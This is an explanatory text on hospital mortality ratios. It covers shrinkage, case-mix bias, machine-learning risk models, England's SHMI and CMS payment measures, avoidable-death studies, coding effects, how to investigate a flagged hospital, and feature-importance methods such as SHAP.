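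Hierarchical models deal with the problem by pulling uncertain results towards the average, which is called shrinkage. They give each hospital an effect of its own, but assume that these effects follow a bell curve, whose width the analyst estimates from the data. A simple version for SMRs is:

adjusted SMR = 1 + w × (SMR − 1), where w = E / (E + 1/v)

Here v is the variance of the hospitals' true SMRs. If their standard deviation is 0.2, v is 0.04 and 1/v is 25. Three hospitals with the same SMR then get different adjusted values:

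| Expected deaths | Observed deaths | SMR | Weight w | Adjusted SMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 1.50 | 0.29 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 150 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 400 | 600 | 1.50 | 0.94 | 1.47 |

Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average. Most small hospitals with extreme SMRs have had unusually good or bad luck, and their next result will probably be closer to 1. The adjusted value is therefore the better estimate for a small hospital.

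Xia and colleagues object that this average hides a trade-off. In their example, a provider with 100 patients has a weight of 0.8. Shrinkage reduces the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.16 if the provider's true result is average, but raises it to 0.52 if the true result is three standard deviations from average. The method therefore works best for ordinary providers and worst for the extreme ones, which regulators most need to find.

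Suppose 20 patients die in a year at a hospital where 10 deaths were expected. Chance would produce 20 or more deaths only about once in 300 years, but shrinkage lowers the hospital's SMR from 2 to 1.29, which looks unremarkable. Shrinkage can also pull hospitals towards the wrong average. If small hospitals do worse as a group because they rarely treat a condition, pulling them towards the average for all hospitals makes them look better than they are.

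Shrinkage therefore seems right for publishing estimates of hospital mortality, but a regulator choosing which hospitals to investigate should also check each hospital's original death count against the funnel limits.

### Why two hospitals' SMRs are not strictly comparable

Even without chance, comparing two hospitals' SMRs can mislead. The SMR uses indirect standardization, which applies a standard set of death rates to each hospital's own patients. It compares each hospital with the standard, but hospitals with different patients are assessed on different mixes of patients. Direct standardization instead applies each hospital's death rates to the same reference population.

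Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, give an example with two hospitals of 5,000 patients each. At both, 3% of urgent patients die, compared with a standard rate of 6%, and 4% of non-urgent patients die, compared with a standard rate of 2%.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Non-urgent patients | 4,000 | 1,000 |
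| Observed deaths | 30 + 160 = 190 | 120 + 40 = 160 |
| Expected deaths | 60 + 80 = 140 | 240 + 20 = 260 |
| SMR | 1.36 | 0.62 |

Any patient would face the same risk at either hospital, but hospital A seems to have 36% more deaths than expected and hospital B 38% fewer. This is because both hospitals do better than expected with urgent patients and worse with the rest, and B has a larger share of urgent patients.

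This problem does not arise if a hospital's death rates differ from the standard by the same proportion in every group. A hospital with 20% more deaths than expected in every group has an SMR of 1.2 whatever its case mix. Otherwise, a hospital's SMR is a weighted average of the ratios in each group, with weights that depend on its own patients.

Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021) prove in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* that a hospital can have lower death rates than another in every patient group and still get a higher SMR. For example, suppose the standard death rates are 2% for low-risk patients and 20% for high-risk patients. Hospital C has lower rates in both groups (3% and 19%) than hospital D (4% and 20%). If C treats 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk patients, it has 46 deaths against 38 expected, for an SMR of 1.21. If D treats 100 low-risk and 900 high-risk patients,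 it has 184 deaths against 182 expected, for an SMR of 1.01.

The practical effect of this bias depends on how much hospitals differ. Pouw and colleagues studied 61 Dutch hospitals whose share of urgent patients ranged from 38% to 76%. When they gave every hospital the average share, the ratios changed by −2.6% to 5.5%, and no hospital moved into or out of the groups with significantly high or low mortality. These results are reassuring, but the study changed only one characteristic at a time. The bias could be larger between a trauma center and a small general hospital, which differ in many ways at once.

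A large hospital also affects the standard by which regulators judge it, because its own patients are in the data used to fit the model. Suppose 15% of its patients die, while 10% of identical patients die at all other hospitals. If the hospital supplies a tenth of the data, its expected death rate is 10.5% and its SMR is 1.43. If it supplies half the data, its expected rate is 12.5% and its SMR is 1.20.

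### Template matching

Direct standardization would avoid the problem of different case mixes, but it needs a reliable death rate for every type of patient at every hospital. With dozens of inputs, most combinations would have few patients or none. To get around this, analysts can use template matching. They choose a representative sample of patients, called the template, find similar patients at each hospital, and compare how many of them died.

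Molling, Vincent and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a template matching algorithm for benchmarking hospital performance*, tried template matching with 550,573 admissions to 117 US veterans' hospitals in 2017. They drew 1,000 random samples of 300 admissions, chose the sample most like the whole system as the template, and looked for 300 matching admissions at each hospital.

The hospitals were too different for one template to work. Psychiatric and substance-abuse cases made up anywhere from 2.7% to 71.0% of a hospital's admissions. When Molling and colleagues matched on 35 or more characteristics, 16–18% of hospitals were a poor match. They got good matches at every hospital only by using five templates for different types of hospital and leaving out laboratory results, which are important signs of how ill a patient is. Samples of 300 also contain few deaths to compare, only 15 per hospital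 if 5% of patients die.

A later version builds a separate template for each hospital from its own patients and compares those patients with similar ones at other hospitals. This makes the comparison easier to explain. In *Interpretability, credibility, and usability of hospital-specific template matching*, McGrath, Takamine and colleagues (2022) showed fictional performance reports to 84 leaders of veterans' hospitals. The leaders interpreted 81.8% of the matching reports correctly, compared with 56.5% of the regression reports. They recognized average mortality in only 12 of the 38 regression reports that showed it.

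A method that is easier to read is not necessarily more accurate, and only about a fifth of the invited leaders took part. But the result suggests that hospital managers could misread many ordinary SMRs as good or bad news. Like an SMR, a hospital-specific template shows how a hospital did with its own kind of patients and does not put all hospitals on one scale.

### When a flexible model can identify the hospital

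Machine learning adds a problem that a higher AUROC can hide. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients, and the two groups are identical in every way that matters. In the first hospital 10% of the patients die, and in the second 15% die.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed deaths | 100 | 150 |
| Expected deaths, model that cannot identify the hospital | 125 | 125 |
| SMR | 0.80 | 1.20 |
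| Expected deaths, model that can identify the hospital | 100 | 150 |
| SMR | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second model predicts deaths better than the first, with an AUROC of 0.56 rather than 0.50 and a slightly better Brier score. Someone choosing between the models on accuracy would pick it, and the comparison would no longer show the 50 extra deaths at the second hospital.

Removing the hospital's name from the data may not prevent this. Testing and coding habits differ between hospitals, and a flexible model can combine many such clues, each harmless by itself, to learn that patients with a certain style of record die more often. Even a model that learned only half of the difference would distort the SMRs, predicting 112.5 and 137.5 deaths and giving SMRs of 0.89 and 1.09. A regression on a short list of clinical measurements is less prone to this problem but can still have it.

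Testing a model on randomly chosen patients will not show whether it has learned each hospital's own death rate, because the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients. It is safer to predict each hospital's deaths with a model fitted only to other hospitals, as Moser and colleagues did by leaving out one unit at a time. The model then cannot learn that hospital's own rate, although it can still learn from hospitals with similar records.

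Another remedy is to give the hospital its own term in the model:

log odds of death = hospital effect + f(patient factors)

Here f is a neural network or another flexible function. The analyst fits f and the hospital effects together, then calculates expected deaths by giving every patient the same typical hospital effect. In the example, a value midway between the two hospitals' effects gives a risk of 12.3%, or 123 expected deaths at each hospital. The SMRs are then 0.81 and 1.22, which again show the difference between the hospitals.

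Van Weenen and Feuerriegel (2020), in *Estimating Risk-Adjusted Hospital Performance*, built such a model from more than 13 million admissions to 1,889 US hospitals, but to predict readmission within 30 days, not death. Its AUROC was 0.730, compared with 0.701 for the hierarchical regression that is standard in US hospital comparisons. They also tried a network that could combine the hospital with the patient factors in any way. That network could not isolate a hospital's effect, and its AUROC was no better, at 0.727, so keeping the hospital separate did not reduce accuracy.

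Van Weenen and Feuerriegel credit the gain to nonlinear relationships and interactions between variables that the regression missed. But the regression used broad disease categories, while the network used individual diagnosis codes, so some of the gain may come from the more detailed inputs. The two methods' estimates of hospital performance were highly correlated. They interpret the remaining differences as systematic errors in the standard method, though a disagreement between two models does not show which one is wrong.

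In *Leveraging Neural Networks to Profile Health Care Providers*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to 3,016 US dialysis facilities, again with readmission as the outcome. They wanted a flexible model because the link between Covid-19 and readmission changed during 2020. They calculated expected readmissions by assuming every facility had the median effect, and tested each facility using its patients' individual risks instead of a Poisson approximation.

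Their simulations suggest that the neural network's extra flexibility helps when the true relationships are complex. With 300 providers and about 100 patients at each, the network and the regression both had an AUROC of 0.815 when the relationships were simple. When the relationships included nonlinear effects and interactions between variables, the network's AUROC was 0.825 and the regression's was 0.762.

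Even with a separate hospital term, part of the hospital's effect can end up in f if the patient factors contain clues to which hospital treated the patient. The method of van Weenen and Feuerriegel could make this more likely because it penalizes large hospital effects to shrink them. Wu and colleagues do not penalize the facility effects, but their network could use such clues too. Analysts therefore still have to choose inputs that describe the patient and not the hospital's habits.

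The two studies also don't show how well the method works for deaths. Readmission is harder to predict than death in hospital and depends more on what happens after discharge. Patients who die cannot be readmitted, so a hospital with many deaths could look good on readmissions.

### How many hospitals change category

A change of model matters most to hospitals when it moves them into or out of a category that brings a penalty or an inspection. How many hospitals move depends heavily on how the regulator defines the categories.

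Wu and colleagues used statistical tests to identify facilities that did worse than expected. They flagged 325 facilities using regression and 320 using a neural network, whereas chance alone would flag about 75. Adjusting for overdispersion reduced the numbers to 122 and 132, a far larger effect than switching from regression to the neural network.

Liu, Stansbury and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting 30-day hospital readmissions using artificial neural networks with medical code embedding*, found more movement when they ranked hospitals and split them into the top fifth, the middle three-fifths and the bottom fifth. For heart attack patients, replacing hierarchical regression with a neural network moved 72 hospitals (6.4%) from the top group to the middle and 37 (3.3%) from the bottom group to the middle.

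Liu and colleagues describe this as reclassifying about 10% of hospitals. But if the outer groups stay the same size, a similar number of hospitals must have moved into them from the middle, which would bring the total closer to 19%. Many of these moves may be trivial, because hospitals on either side of a cutoff can have almost identical results, and a tiny change in the model can swap them.

The network also differed from the regression in its inputs, using thousands of diagnosis and procedure codes rather than 29 groups of illnesses. Procedures partly reflect how a hospital chooses to treat its patients, so the network's greater accuracy does not prove that it compares hospitals more fairly.

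*Comparison of three different methods for risk adjustment in neonatal medicine* found few changes among nine clinics. Across seven outcomes and four approaches, including no adjustment, clinics moved from one side of a ratio of 1 to the other in 14 of 252 possible cases, all with ratios close to 1. Molling and colleagues, however, found substantial differences between regression and template matching, and between versions of template matching.

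A regulator can check this before publishing by running two or three defensible models and reporting which hospitals are outside the limits under all of them. The invented unit would be within the limits under at least one model, so it would not be reported.

### Septic shock in Catalonia

*RADAR-Septic Shock* (Reina-Aguilar, Yébenes and colleagues, 2026) used discharge records from publicly funded hospitals in Catalonia, Spain, to compare deaths from septic shock, a severe infection with dangerously low blood pressure. There were 6,522 episodes in 2024, and 32.7% of the patients died in hospital. The model was a logistic regression with an AUROC of 0.739. Two hospitals had significantly more deaths than expected, and two had significantly fewer.

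The full registry covers 41 hospitals, and the comparison included only those with more than 20 cases a year. If about 40 hospitals were all ordinary, 95% intervals would still put about one in each group by chance. Finding two in each is therefore weak evidence that any particular hospital is unusual. The smallest hospitals were also unlikely to get a clear result, because with 21 patients and about seven expected deaths, chance could easily put the SMR anywhere between 0.4 and 1.6.

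The model adjusts for dialysis and mechanical ventilation, although poor care can create the need for both. It also adjusts for whether the septic shock developed after admission, which multiplies the odds of death by 1.8 and would, for example, raise a patient's predicted risk from 30% to 44%. Adjusting for this makes sense when comparing how well hospitals treat septic shock, but not how well they prevent it.

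A recorded resistant infection has the opposite effect, multiplying the odds of death by 0.64. Reina-Aguilar and colleagues suggest that this is because patients who survive longer have more time for a test to find resistant bacteria, not because the bacteria protect them. A hospital that tests more thoroughly could therefore have fewer expected deaths and a higher SMR.

The comparison also has the weakness of counting only deaths in hospital. In 2024, 2,525 patients died within 30 days but only 2,134 died in hospital, so the comparison misses at least 391 early deaths. Reina-Aguilar and colleagues present the results as a way to choose hospitals for a detailed local audit, not as proof that those hospitals provide worse care.

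## Finding out whether a high ratio means poor care

If a hospital's ratio is outside the funnel limits, chance alone probably doesn't explain why it differs from the average. The cause may be its care, its patients, its records or the services around it. Officials in England and the United States attach consequences to mortality figures, so it matters how often a high ratio means poor care.

### How England and the United States use the figures

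England's official figure, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), is an SMR for each trust, a public organization that runs one or more hospitals. It counts deaths in hospital or within 30 days of discharge. NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* release for April 2025 to March 2026 covers 118 trusts, about 9.3 million discharges and 282,000 deaths. Eleven trusts had more deaths than expected, eight had fewer, and 99 were within the expected range.

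Five of the 11 trusts flagged as high had also been high a year earlier, and seven of the eight flagged as low had also been low. If chance alone produced the flags, about one trust in each group would have repeated its result. The trusts therefore seem to differ in some lasting way, but the difference could be in their patients, their record-keeping or their care.

NHS England says the SHMI is not a measure of quality. It compares a high result to a "smoke alarm" that should prompt further investigation, and says a normal or low result does not prove that care is good. It also warns against treating the gap between observed and expected deaths as a count of avoidable deaths.

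Yet NHS England also grades trusts on the SHMI, which is one of about 35 metrics that its *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* applies to a typical acute trust. Officials average each trust's scores, place the trust in one of four segments and rank it in public league tables, which NHS England updated on September 10, 2026. If a trust is in the bottom two segments and its leadership also has a poor rating, it can face enforcement action and limits on executives' pay.

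NHS England's 2025/26 scoring rules gave a trust 1 point if its SHMI was "better than expected", 2 if it was as expected and 3 if it was "worse than expected". The statistical release uses "lower" and "higher" instead, so the scoring rules turned a reason to investigate into a judgement of care. The rules also do not fit well with NHS England's methodology manual, which says that a scored metric should, where possible, need no "excessive caveats".

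The SHMI's direct effect on a trust's rank is small. If a trust has 30 scored metrics, raising its SHMI score from 2 to 3 raises its average score by 0.03. That matters only near a boundary between segments. For example, a rise from 2.32 to 2.35 moves the trust from segment 2 to segment 3.

In the United States, mortality affects payment more directly. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a rule issued on July 31, revises five measures of death within 30 days, for patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and those who have coronary bypass surgery. The revised measures add patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, and cover two years instead of three. More than half of Medicare's members are now in Medicare Advantage. If the same is true of a hospital's Medicare patients, the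 number counted each year at least doubles, so two years of the new data include at least a third more patients than three years of the old.

CMS will first use the revised measures in its reporting program, for payments in fiscal year 2028. As with the hybrid measure, that program penalizes only hospitals that fail to meet its requirements. From fiscal year 2032, the measures will also count in the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program, which withholds 2% of participating hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money according to performance. A hospital could then lose income because of a high death rate before anyone has investigated the cause.

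### Comparing the ratio with avoidable deaths

One way to test a ratio is to read the records of patients who died and judge whether better care would have saved them. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) had experienced doctors review 100 randomly chosen deaths at each of 34 English trusts. The doctors judged 123 of the 3,400 deaths (3.6%) avoidable, meaning that better care would more likely than not have prevented them. They rated only four of those "definitely" avoidable.

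Hogan and colleagues then compared each trust's share of avoidable deaths with its SHMI and with the older Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio (HSMR), which sets the average at 100 instead of 1. Trusts with an HSMR 10 points higher had a share of avoidable deaths 0.3 percentage points higher (95% interval −0.2 to 0.7). The corresponding difference for the SHMI was also 0.3 percentage points (−0.3 to 1.0).

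Those numbers are far too small for most excess deaths to be avoidable. Suppose two trusts each have 100 expected deaths, but 105 patients die at the first and 115 at the second. If 3.6% of the deaths at the first trust were avoidable, and the second had the same number of avoidable deaths plus all ten extra ones, about 12% of the second trust's deaths would be avoidable, more than eight points higher than at the first. Even a difference of 0.7 points, the top of the HSMR interval, would mean that only about one of the ten extra deaths was avoidable.

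But the study doesn't rule out a modest link. Hogan and colleagues had set 0.5 as the smallest coefficient that would be clinically important, and both intervals extend beyond it. Pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately about which deaths were avoidable (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and such errors make real differences between trusts harder to detect. Reviewers could also easily have looked up a trust's ratio, and a high one may have made them more critical, which would exaggerate any link.

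In *Case-mix adjusted hospital mortality is a poor proxy for preventable mortality*, Girling, Hofer and Wu (2012) explain why a high SMR would be only weakly linked to preventable deaths. If only a small share of deaths are preventable, total mortality mostly reflects the others. Girling and colleagues modeled the hospitals with the highest 2.5% of SMRs and calculated what share would also be among the worst 2.5% for preventable deaths. The share is at most 9% if 6% of hospital deaths are preventable, and could reach 30% if 15% are. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* found that only 8.4% of deaths in a Canadian hospital were even "possibly preventable".

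The 9% figure is based on a very narrow target, since a hospital just outside the worst 2.5% counts as a false alarm. If SMRs and preventable death rates both follow bell curves, 9% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. About three quarters of the hospitals with the highest SMRs would then have more preventable deaths than average, and about four in ten would be in the worst fifth. These are best-case estimates, because 9% is an upper limit. A high ratio could still be a reasonable guide to where to look first, even though it is a very poor way to identify the worst hospitals.

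Lilford and Pronovost (2010), in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, call the practice "a bad idea that just won't go away" and argue that high ratios should not trigger public inquiries. A systematic review, *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, found inconsistent evidence. It attributes the inconsistency partly to different risk-adjustment methods flagging different hospitals, but only six of the studies it covered had recalculated their results with another method.

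Ratios for single conditions may indicate poor care better than one ratio for a whole hospital. Hogan and colleagues cite studies that linked death rates for heart attack, pneumonia and severe sepsis to measures of care, such as whether staff followed clinical guidelines. This favors CMS's five separate measures over the SHMI, although each covers fewer deaths and so is more affected by chance.

Ranking hospitals by avoidable deaths instead would not solve the problem. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, criticized a British government plan to do this by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year. One of their objections is that reviewers can't reliably tell whether a particular death was avoidable. The numbers are also too small. England had 141 acute trusts when Hogan and colleagues drew their sample, so reviewers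 would examine about 14 deaths per trust each year. If 3.6% of those deaths were avoidable, the average trust would have about one avoidable death in its sample every two years.

### The constant risk fallacy

Risk adjustment usually assumes that a recorded factor, such as a diagnosis or an emergency admission, carries the same risk in every hospital. Making this assumption when it is false is called the constant risk fallacy, and adjusting for the factor can then make a comparison less fair. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* gives the example of two identical unconscious stroke patients. One hospital records a stroke and the other records syncope (fainting), which is usually much less dangerous. The second patient gets a much lower predicted risk, so that patient's death would count more heavily against the hospital.

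The same thing can happen with comorbidities. Suppose two hospitals each treat 200 frail patients with a 25% risk of death and 800 others with a 5% risk, and care is the same at both. Hospital A records the comorbidities of all its frail patients, but hospital B records them for only half. A model fitted to the two hospitals together assigns a 25% risk to patients with recorded comorbidities and a 6.2% risk to everyone else.

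| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Frail patients with illnesses recorded | 200 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Death rate among patients with none recorded | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| Observed deaths | 90 | 90 |
| Expected deaths | 99 | 81 |
| SMR | 0.91 | 1.12 |

The two hospitals have the same raw death rate, and only the adjustment makes hospital B look worse. Patients with no recorded illness die more often at hospital B because that group includes 100 frail patients.

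Mohammed and colleagues (2009) tested the assumption that each factor in the English HSMR has the same relationship with death in different hospitals. According to *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients*, they found that the relationship varied considerably for comorbidity and type of admission, possibly because coding and admission practices differ between hospitals. For example, if one hospital admits people with mild chest pain overnight and another tests them and sends them home, emergency patients admitted to the first will have a lower average risk of death.

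A difference of this kind could come from faulty records, but a hospital that gave poor care to patients with several illnesses would also have an unusually strong link between comorbidity and death. Only a check of the original notes can show whether the patients or their care differed.

### Coding depth, palliative care and same-day patients

Coding depth is the number of diagnoses that staff record for each patient. Greater depth usually raises expected deaths and lowers the ratio, which can affect national trends as well as comparisons between hospitals. Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues (2013), in *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*, calculated that the SHMI (where 100 is the average) fell from 112 to 85, while admissions rose by 8% and deaths fell by only 5%. These figures imply that expected deaths per admission rose by about 16%. Patients may have become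 older and sicker, but fuller recording of the same illnesses would also have raised expected deaths.

A trust can therefore lower its SHMI by paying coders to read the notes more carefully. This is legitimate if patients really had the recorded illnesses on arrival, and it may even make the comparison fairer. But it is also cheaper than improving care, and trusts that can't afford more coders look worse. NHS England publishes coding depth alongside the SHMI so that readers can check for this. In the 2025–26 release, it also advises caution about nine trusts with many invalid diagnosis codes and two with missing records.

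Palliative coding is a larger temptation because the HSMR adjusts for it and patients with a palliative code have a very high risk of death. Suppose a trust has 500 observed and 500 expected deaths, then adds a palliative code to 100 patients whose average predicted risk was 30%. If the code raises that risk to 80%, expected deaths rise to 550 and the HSMR falls from 100 to 91, although nothing has changed for the patients.

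As Hogan and colleagues point out, palliative coding doesn't affect the SHMI. This removes the temptation to code more patients as palliative, but it also means that trusts that care for many dying people have too few expected deaths. *Assessing the quality of hospitals*, a 2010 editorial, notes that some people die in hospital because other forms of care are not available. Counting deaths for 30 days after discharge helps when a hospital sends dying patients elsewhere, but not when a good local hospice means that they never enter the hospital. A hospital in an area without a good hospice can therefore have a higher SHMI even if its care is just as good.

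A change in which patients are counted can also move the SHMI. In same-day emergency care, staff assess, treat and discharge a patient within a day. Some trusts now record these patients in a different national dataset from the one used to calculate the SHMI, and NHS England warns that this may raise their SHMI. The likely reason is that same-day patients are less ill than others with the same diagnosis. Suppose a trust has 2,000 observed and 2,000 expected deaths, including 50 observed and 150 expected among its same-day patients. Without those patients, it has 1,950 observed deaths against 1,850 expected, and the ratio rises from 1.00 to 1.05. If every trust switched at once, refitting the model would correct most of the error. While only some have switched, those trusts are at a disadvantage.

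### When better hospitals treat sicker patients

Ordinary regression can also misjudge hospitals when the quality of care is related to how ill the patients are, as happens if the best hospitals attract the most difficult cases. In the example below, 20% of high-risk patients and 5% of low-risk patients would die with average care. In both groups, the death rate is a fifth lower than that at the better hospital and a fifth higher at the worse one.

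| | Better hospital | Worse hospital |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients (death rate) | 800 (16%) | 200 (24%) |
| Low-risk patients (death rate) | 200 (4%) | 800 (6%) |
| Observed deaths | 136 | 96 |
| SMR against average care | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| SMR from a regression without hospital terms | 0.89 | 1.20 |

Most of the high-risk patients were at the better hospital, so the regression underestimates how dangerous their condition is. It gives them a risk of 17.6% instead of 20%, and nearly half of the better hospital's advantage disappears.

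In *Ranking hospitals when performance and risk factors are correlated*, Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2019) simulated 10,000 patients in 200 hospitals. They knew each hospital's true quality, so they could count how many hospitals each method put in the correct fifth of the ranking. When quality and patient risk were unrelated, all the methods did about equally well. When the two were related, in either direction, ordinary regression and the hierarchical model that CMS uses did worse. Adding patients improved every method but did not remove the distortion.

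A fixed-effects model performed better. It gives each hospital its own term without assuming that the terms follow a bell curve, so it estimates a risk factor's effect by comparing patients within the same hospital. The most reliable measure from this model was excess risk, the observed death rate minus the expected one. The model's ratio of observed to expected deaths performed worse than an ordinary SMR when the better hospitals treated much healthier patients.

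Roessler and colleagues mention a second way that quality of care and recorded risk can become related. German hospital data do not show which conditions were present on admission, so some recorded comorbidities may be complications of poor care. A fixed-effects model helps less with this problem because it still counts those complications as part of the patient's original risk.

### Mid Staffordshire and the case for a screen

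The best-known example used to support mortality ratios is Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust with high ratios in the mid-2000s. The Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, began investigating in 2008 after alerts about deaths among emergency patients, and found serious failings in their care. A public inquiry led by Robert Francis reported in 2013, and the government responded by asking Bruce Keogh, the national medical director, to review 14 other trusts whose HSMR or SHMI had been high for two consecutive years. Eleven went into special measures, a program of close supervision for failing trusts.

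These cases show that a high ratio can lead investigators to a bad hospital, but not how often it does, because Keogh's teams did not make the same visits to trusts with normal ratios. The teams also knew that the trusts had been chosen for their high mortality, which may have made them look harder for poor care. *The death of death rates?*, an editorial on the study by Hogan and colleagues, asks whether high mortality was the best way to choose the trusts. At Mid Staffordshire, relatives had also been complaining about the care, so the ratio was not the only warning.

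*SHMI, the new indicator for measuring hospital mortality*, written for The King's Fund by a member of the panel that developed the SHMI, makes a modest case for continuing to publish ratios. It accepts that no single figure can measure a hospital's quality, but argues that hospitals should still use imperfect information and that mortality figures have sometimes helped to uncover serious failures. It also warns that people may ignore the caveats and wrongly label a hospital as poor.

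This is a good argument for using ratios as a screen. The SHMI uses data that hospitals already collect, 11 flagged trusts is a manageable number to investigate, and a false alarm takes up some staff time. The argument is much weaker for league tables and payments, where a false alarm can lose a hospital money or damage its reputation before anyone investigates. A screen also needs other checks, such as complaints, clinical audits and staff surveys, because many hospitals with poor care will have normal ratios.

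### What a better algorithm can fix

Machine learning can help when the records contain the right information but a simple regression uses it badly. Including a term for each hospital in the model can also reduce the error that arises when better hospitals treat sicker patients.

Coding differences are harder to correct for. A flexible model might learn from other clues in the records that patients with no recorded illness are more likely to die at hospital B, and so remove the false difference between the hospitals. But any model that can identify the hospital could also hide a real difference in care. The training data contain the same pattern whether coding or care is the cause, so even a more accurate algorithm cannot distinguish the two.

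Better inputs can help more here than a better algorithm. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* describes a model that uses blood results and vital signs instead of diagnosis codes. Two identical patients should have similar blood results, even though they may get different diagnoses. The paper also describes these measurements as safe from gaming, which seems right for the values themselves but not for the choice of whom to test and when.

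Only a small share of hospital deaths are avoidable, and no algorithm can change that. The average trust in the latest SHMI release had about 2,390 deaths. If 3.6% were avoidable, that would be 86 deaths. If a trust had twice that many avoidable deaths and the model adjusted perfectly for its patients, its SMR would be only 1.04, which is about the limit of what chance alone would often produce in a year. Five years of data would distinguish this excess from chance, but a small difference in coding or hospice provision could easily produce one as large.

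### Investigating a flagged hospital

Investigators should usually start with the explanations that are quickest to check. The usual order is the data, the case mix, the hospital's structure, its processes of care and finally the performance of individual staff. The hospital should act at once on any sign that patients are in immediate danger, such as a cluster of unexpected deaths after one procedure.

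The first check of the data is to look at observed and expected deaths separately, because the ratio can rise even when deaths have not. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, did this for a trust in Shropshire whose HSMR had risen from 99 to 118 in a year. Observed deaths had stayed stable, while expected deaths had fallen. If observed deaths were unchanged, expected deaths must have fallen by about 16% to produce that rise. The main cause appeared to be shallower coding at one of the trust's two hospitals.

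If the data are sound, investigators can next check whether the patients differ in ways the model misses. They can break the ratio down by diagnosis, age, type of admission and day of the week, and compare the hospital's referral patterns with those of similar hospitals. Excess deaths among patients transferred from elsewhere suggest a different explanation than excess deaths among patients admitted for planned surgery. It also helps to check whether a nearby hospice has closed or the hospital has changed which emergency patients it admits.

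Structure means the resources available for care, such as nurses, intensive care beds, scanners and senior doctors at night. If excess deaths occur only at weekends, investigators might compare weekend and weekday staffing, though patients who come in at weekends may also be sicker.

Processes are what staff do, including how soon they give antibiotics for sepsis or respond to a worsening early warning score. Measuring them is often more informative than counting deaths, because many more patients receive antibiotics late than die as a result. Reviewers should also examine case notes from a comparison hospital, without knowing which hospital has the high ratio. They should include survivors, because a delay that seems to have caused a death may be just as common among patients who recovered.

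Individual doctors and nurses come last in the investigation because a patient's care usually involves many people, and few clinicians have enough patient deaths for a reliable comparison. A surgeon may also have a high ratio because they accept difficult cases, and blaming them for it could make colleagues less willing to operate on such patients.

Investigators should keep looking after they find one explanation. Once they have corrected the coding, they should recalculate the ratio and see whether any excess remains. Even a normal ratio would not rule out poor care. The Ockenden review later examined the Shropshire trust and reported in 2022 that about 200 babies might have survived with better maternity care. A ratio for a whole hospital, where most of the patients who die are older, was unlikely to reveal poor maternity care.

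## Reading feature importance: what the model says drives deaths

A hospital investigating a high ratio of actual to predicted deaths may have a ranking of the inputs that most affect its mortality model's predictions. Developers produce these rankings with measures of feature importance, and papers often call the top inputs "drivers" of mortality, though an input can rank first without causing any deaths. The rankings help explain the model's predictions, but not why more patients died than predicted.

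### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when one of its inputs becomes useless. To calculate it for lactate, an analyst:

1. measures the model's AUROC on patients from outside the training data, say 0.86;
2. shuffles the lactate results among those patients, so that each has someone else's, and leaves the other inputs alone;
3. runs the same model on the altered records and measures the AUROC again, say 0.83;
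4. repeats the shuffle several times and averages the fall, here 0.03.

The analyst does the same for every other input and ranks all the inputs by the size of the fall. The analyst does not refit the model, so the result shows how much this model relies on lactate, not how well a new model could do without it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) lists other ways to rank inputs, such as by the largest contribution an input can make for any patient, and concludes that no single measure is best.

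### SHAP values for one patient

SHAP values divide one patient's prediction among the inputs. They come from a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a payout fairly among the players of a game. The calculation starts from the average prediction and gives each input a positive or negative share of the difference. For many models the shares are in log odds:

| | Log odds |
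|---|---|
| Baseline (10% risk) | −2.20 |
| High lactate | +0.9 |
| Age | +0.6 |
| Low coma score | +0.4 |
| Planned surgery | −0.5 |
| Total | −0.80 |

Log odds of −0.80 correspond to a risk of 31%. The baseline is an average of log odds, so the 10% risk it converts to is usually a little below the actual death rate.

Lactate's share of 0.9 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.5. Without it, the other shares would give a risk of 15%.

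An analyst can read each input's share of a prediction from its curve in a generalized additive model, but in a model with hundreds of trees, the effect of one input can depend on another. Suppose high lactate is more dangerous in older patients. For one patient, using only lactate raises the predicted log odds of death by 0.7, using only age raises them by 0.4, and using both raises them by 1.5. Lactate therefore adds 0.7 if it comes first and 1.1 if it comes after age, and its SHAP value is the average, 0.9. Age adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes after lactate, so its SHAP value is 0.6.

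Ang, Nambiar and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretable Intensive Care Unit Mortality Risk Calculator*, give the general formula for a model with p inputs:

SHAP value of input i = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

S is a set of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the prediction from S alone. The sum covers every possible S, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so a model with 27 inputs has about 134 million. Software therefore uses shortcuts for tree models and random samples for most others. Sampling can change the result, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that repeated runs on the same prediction could rank different inputs first.

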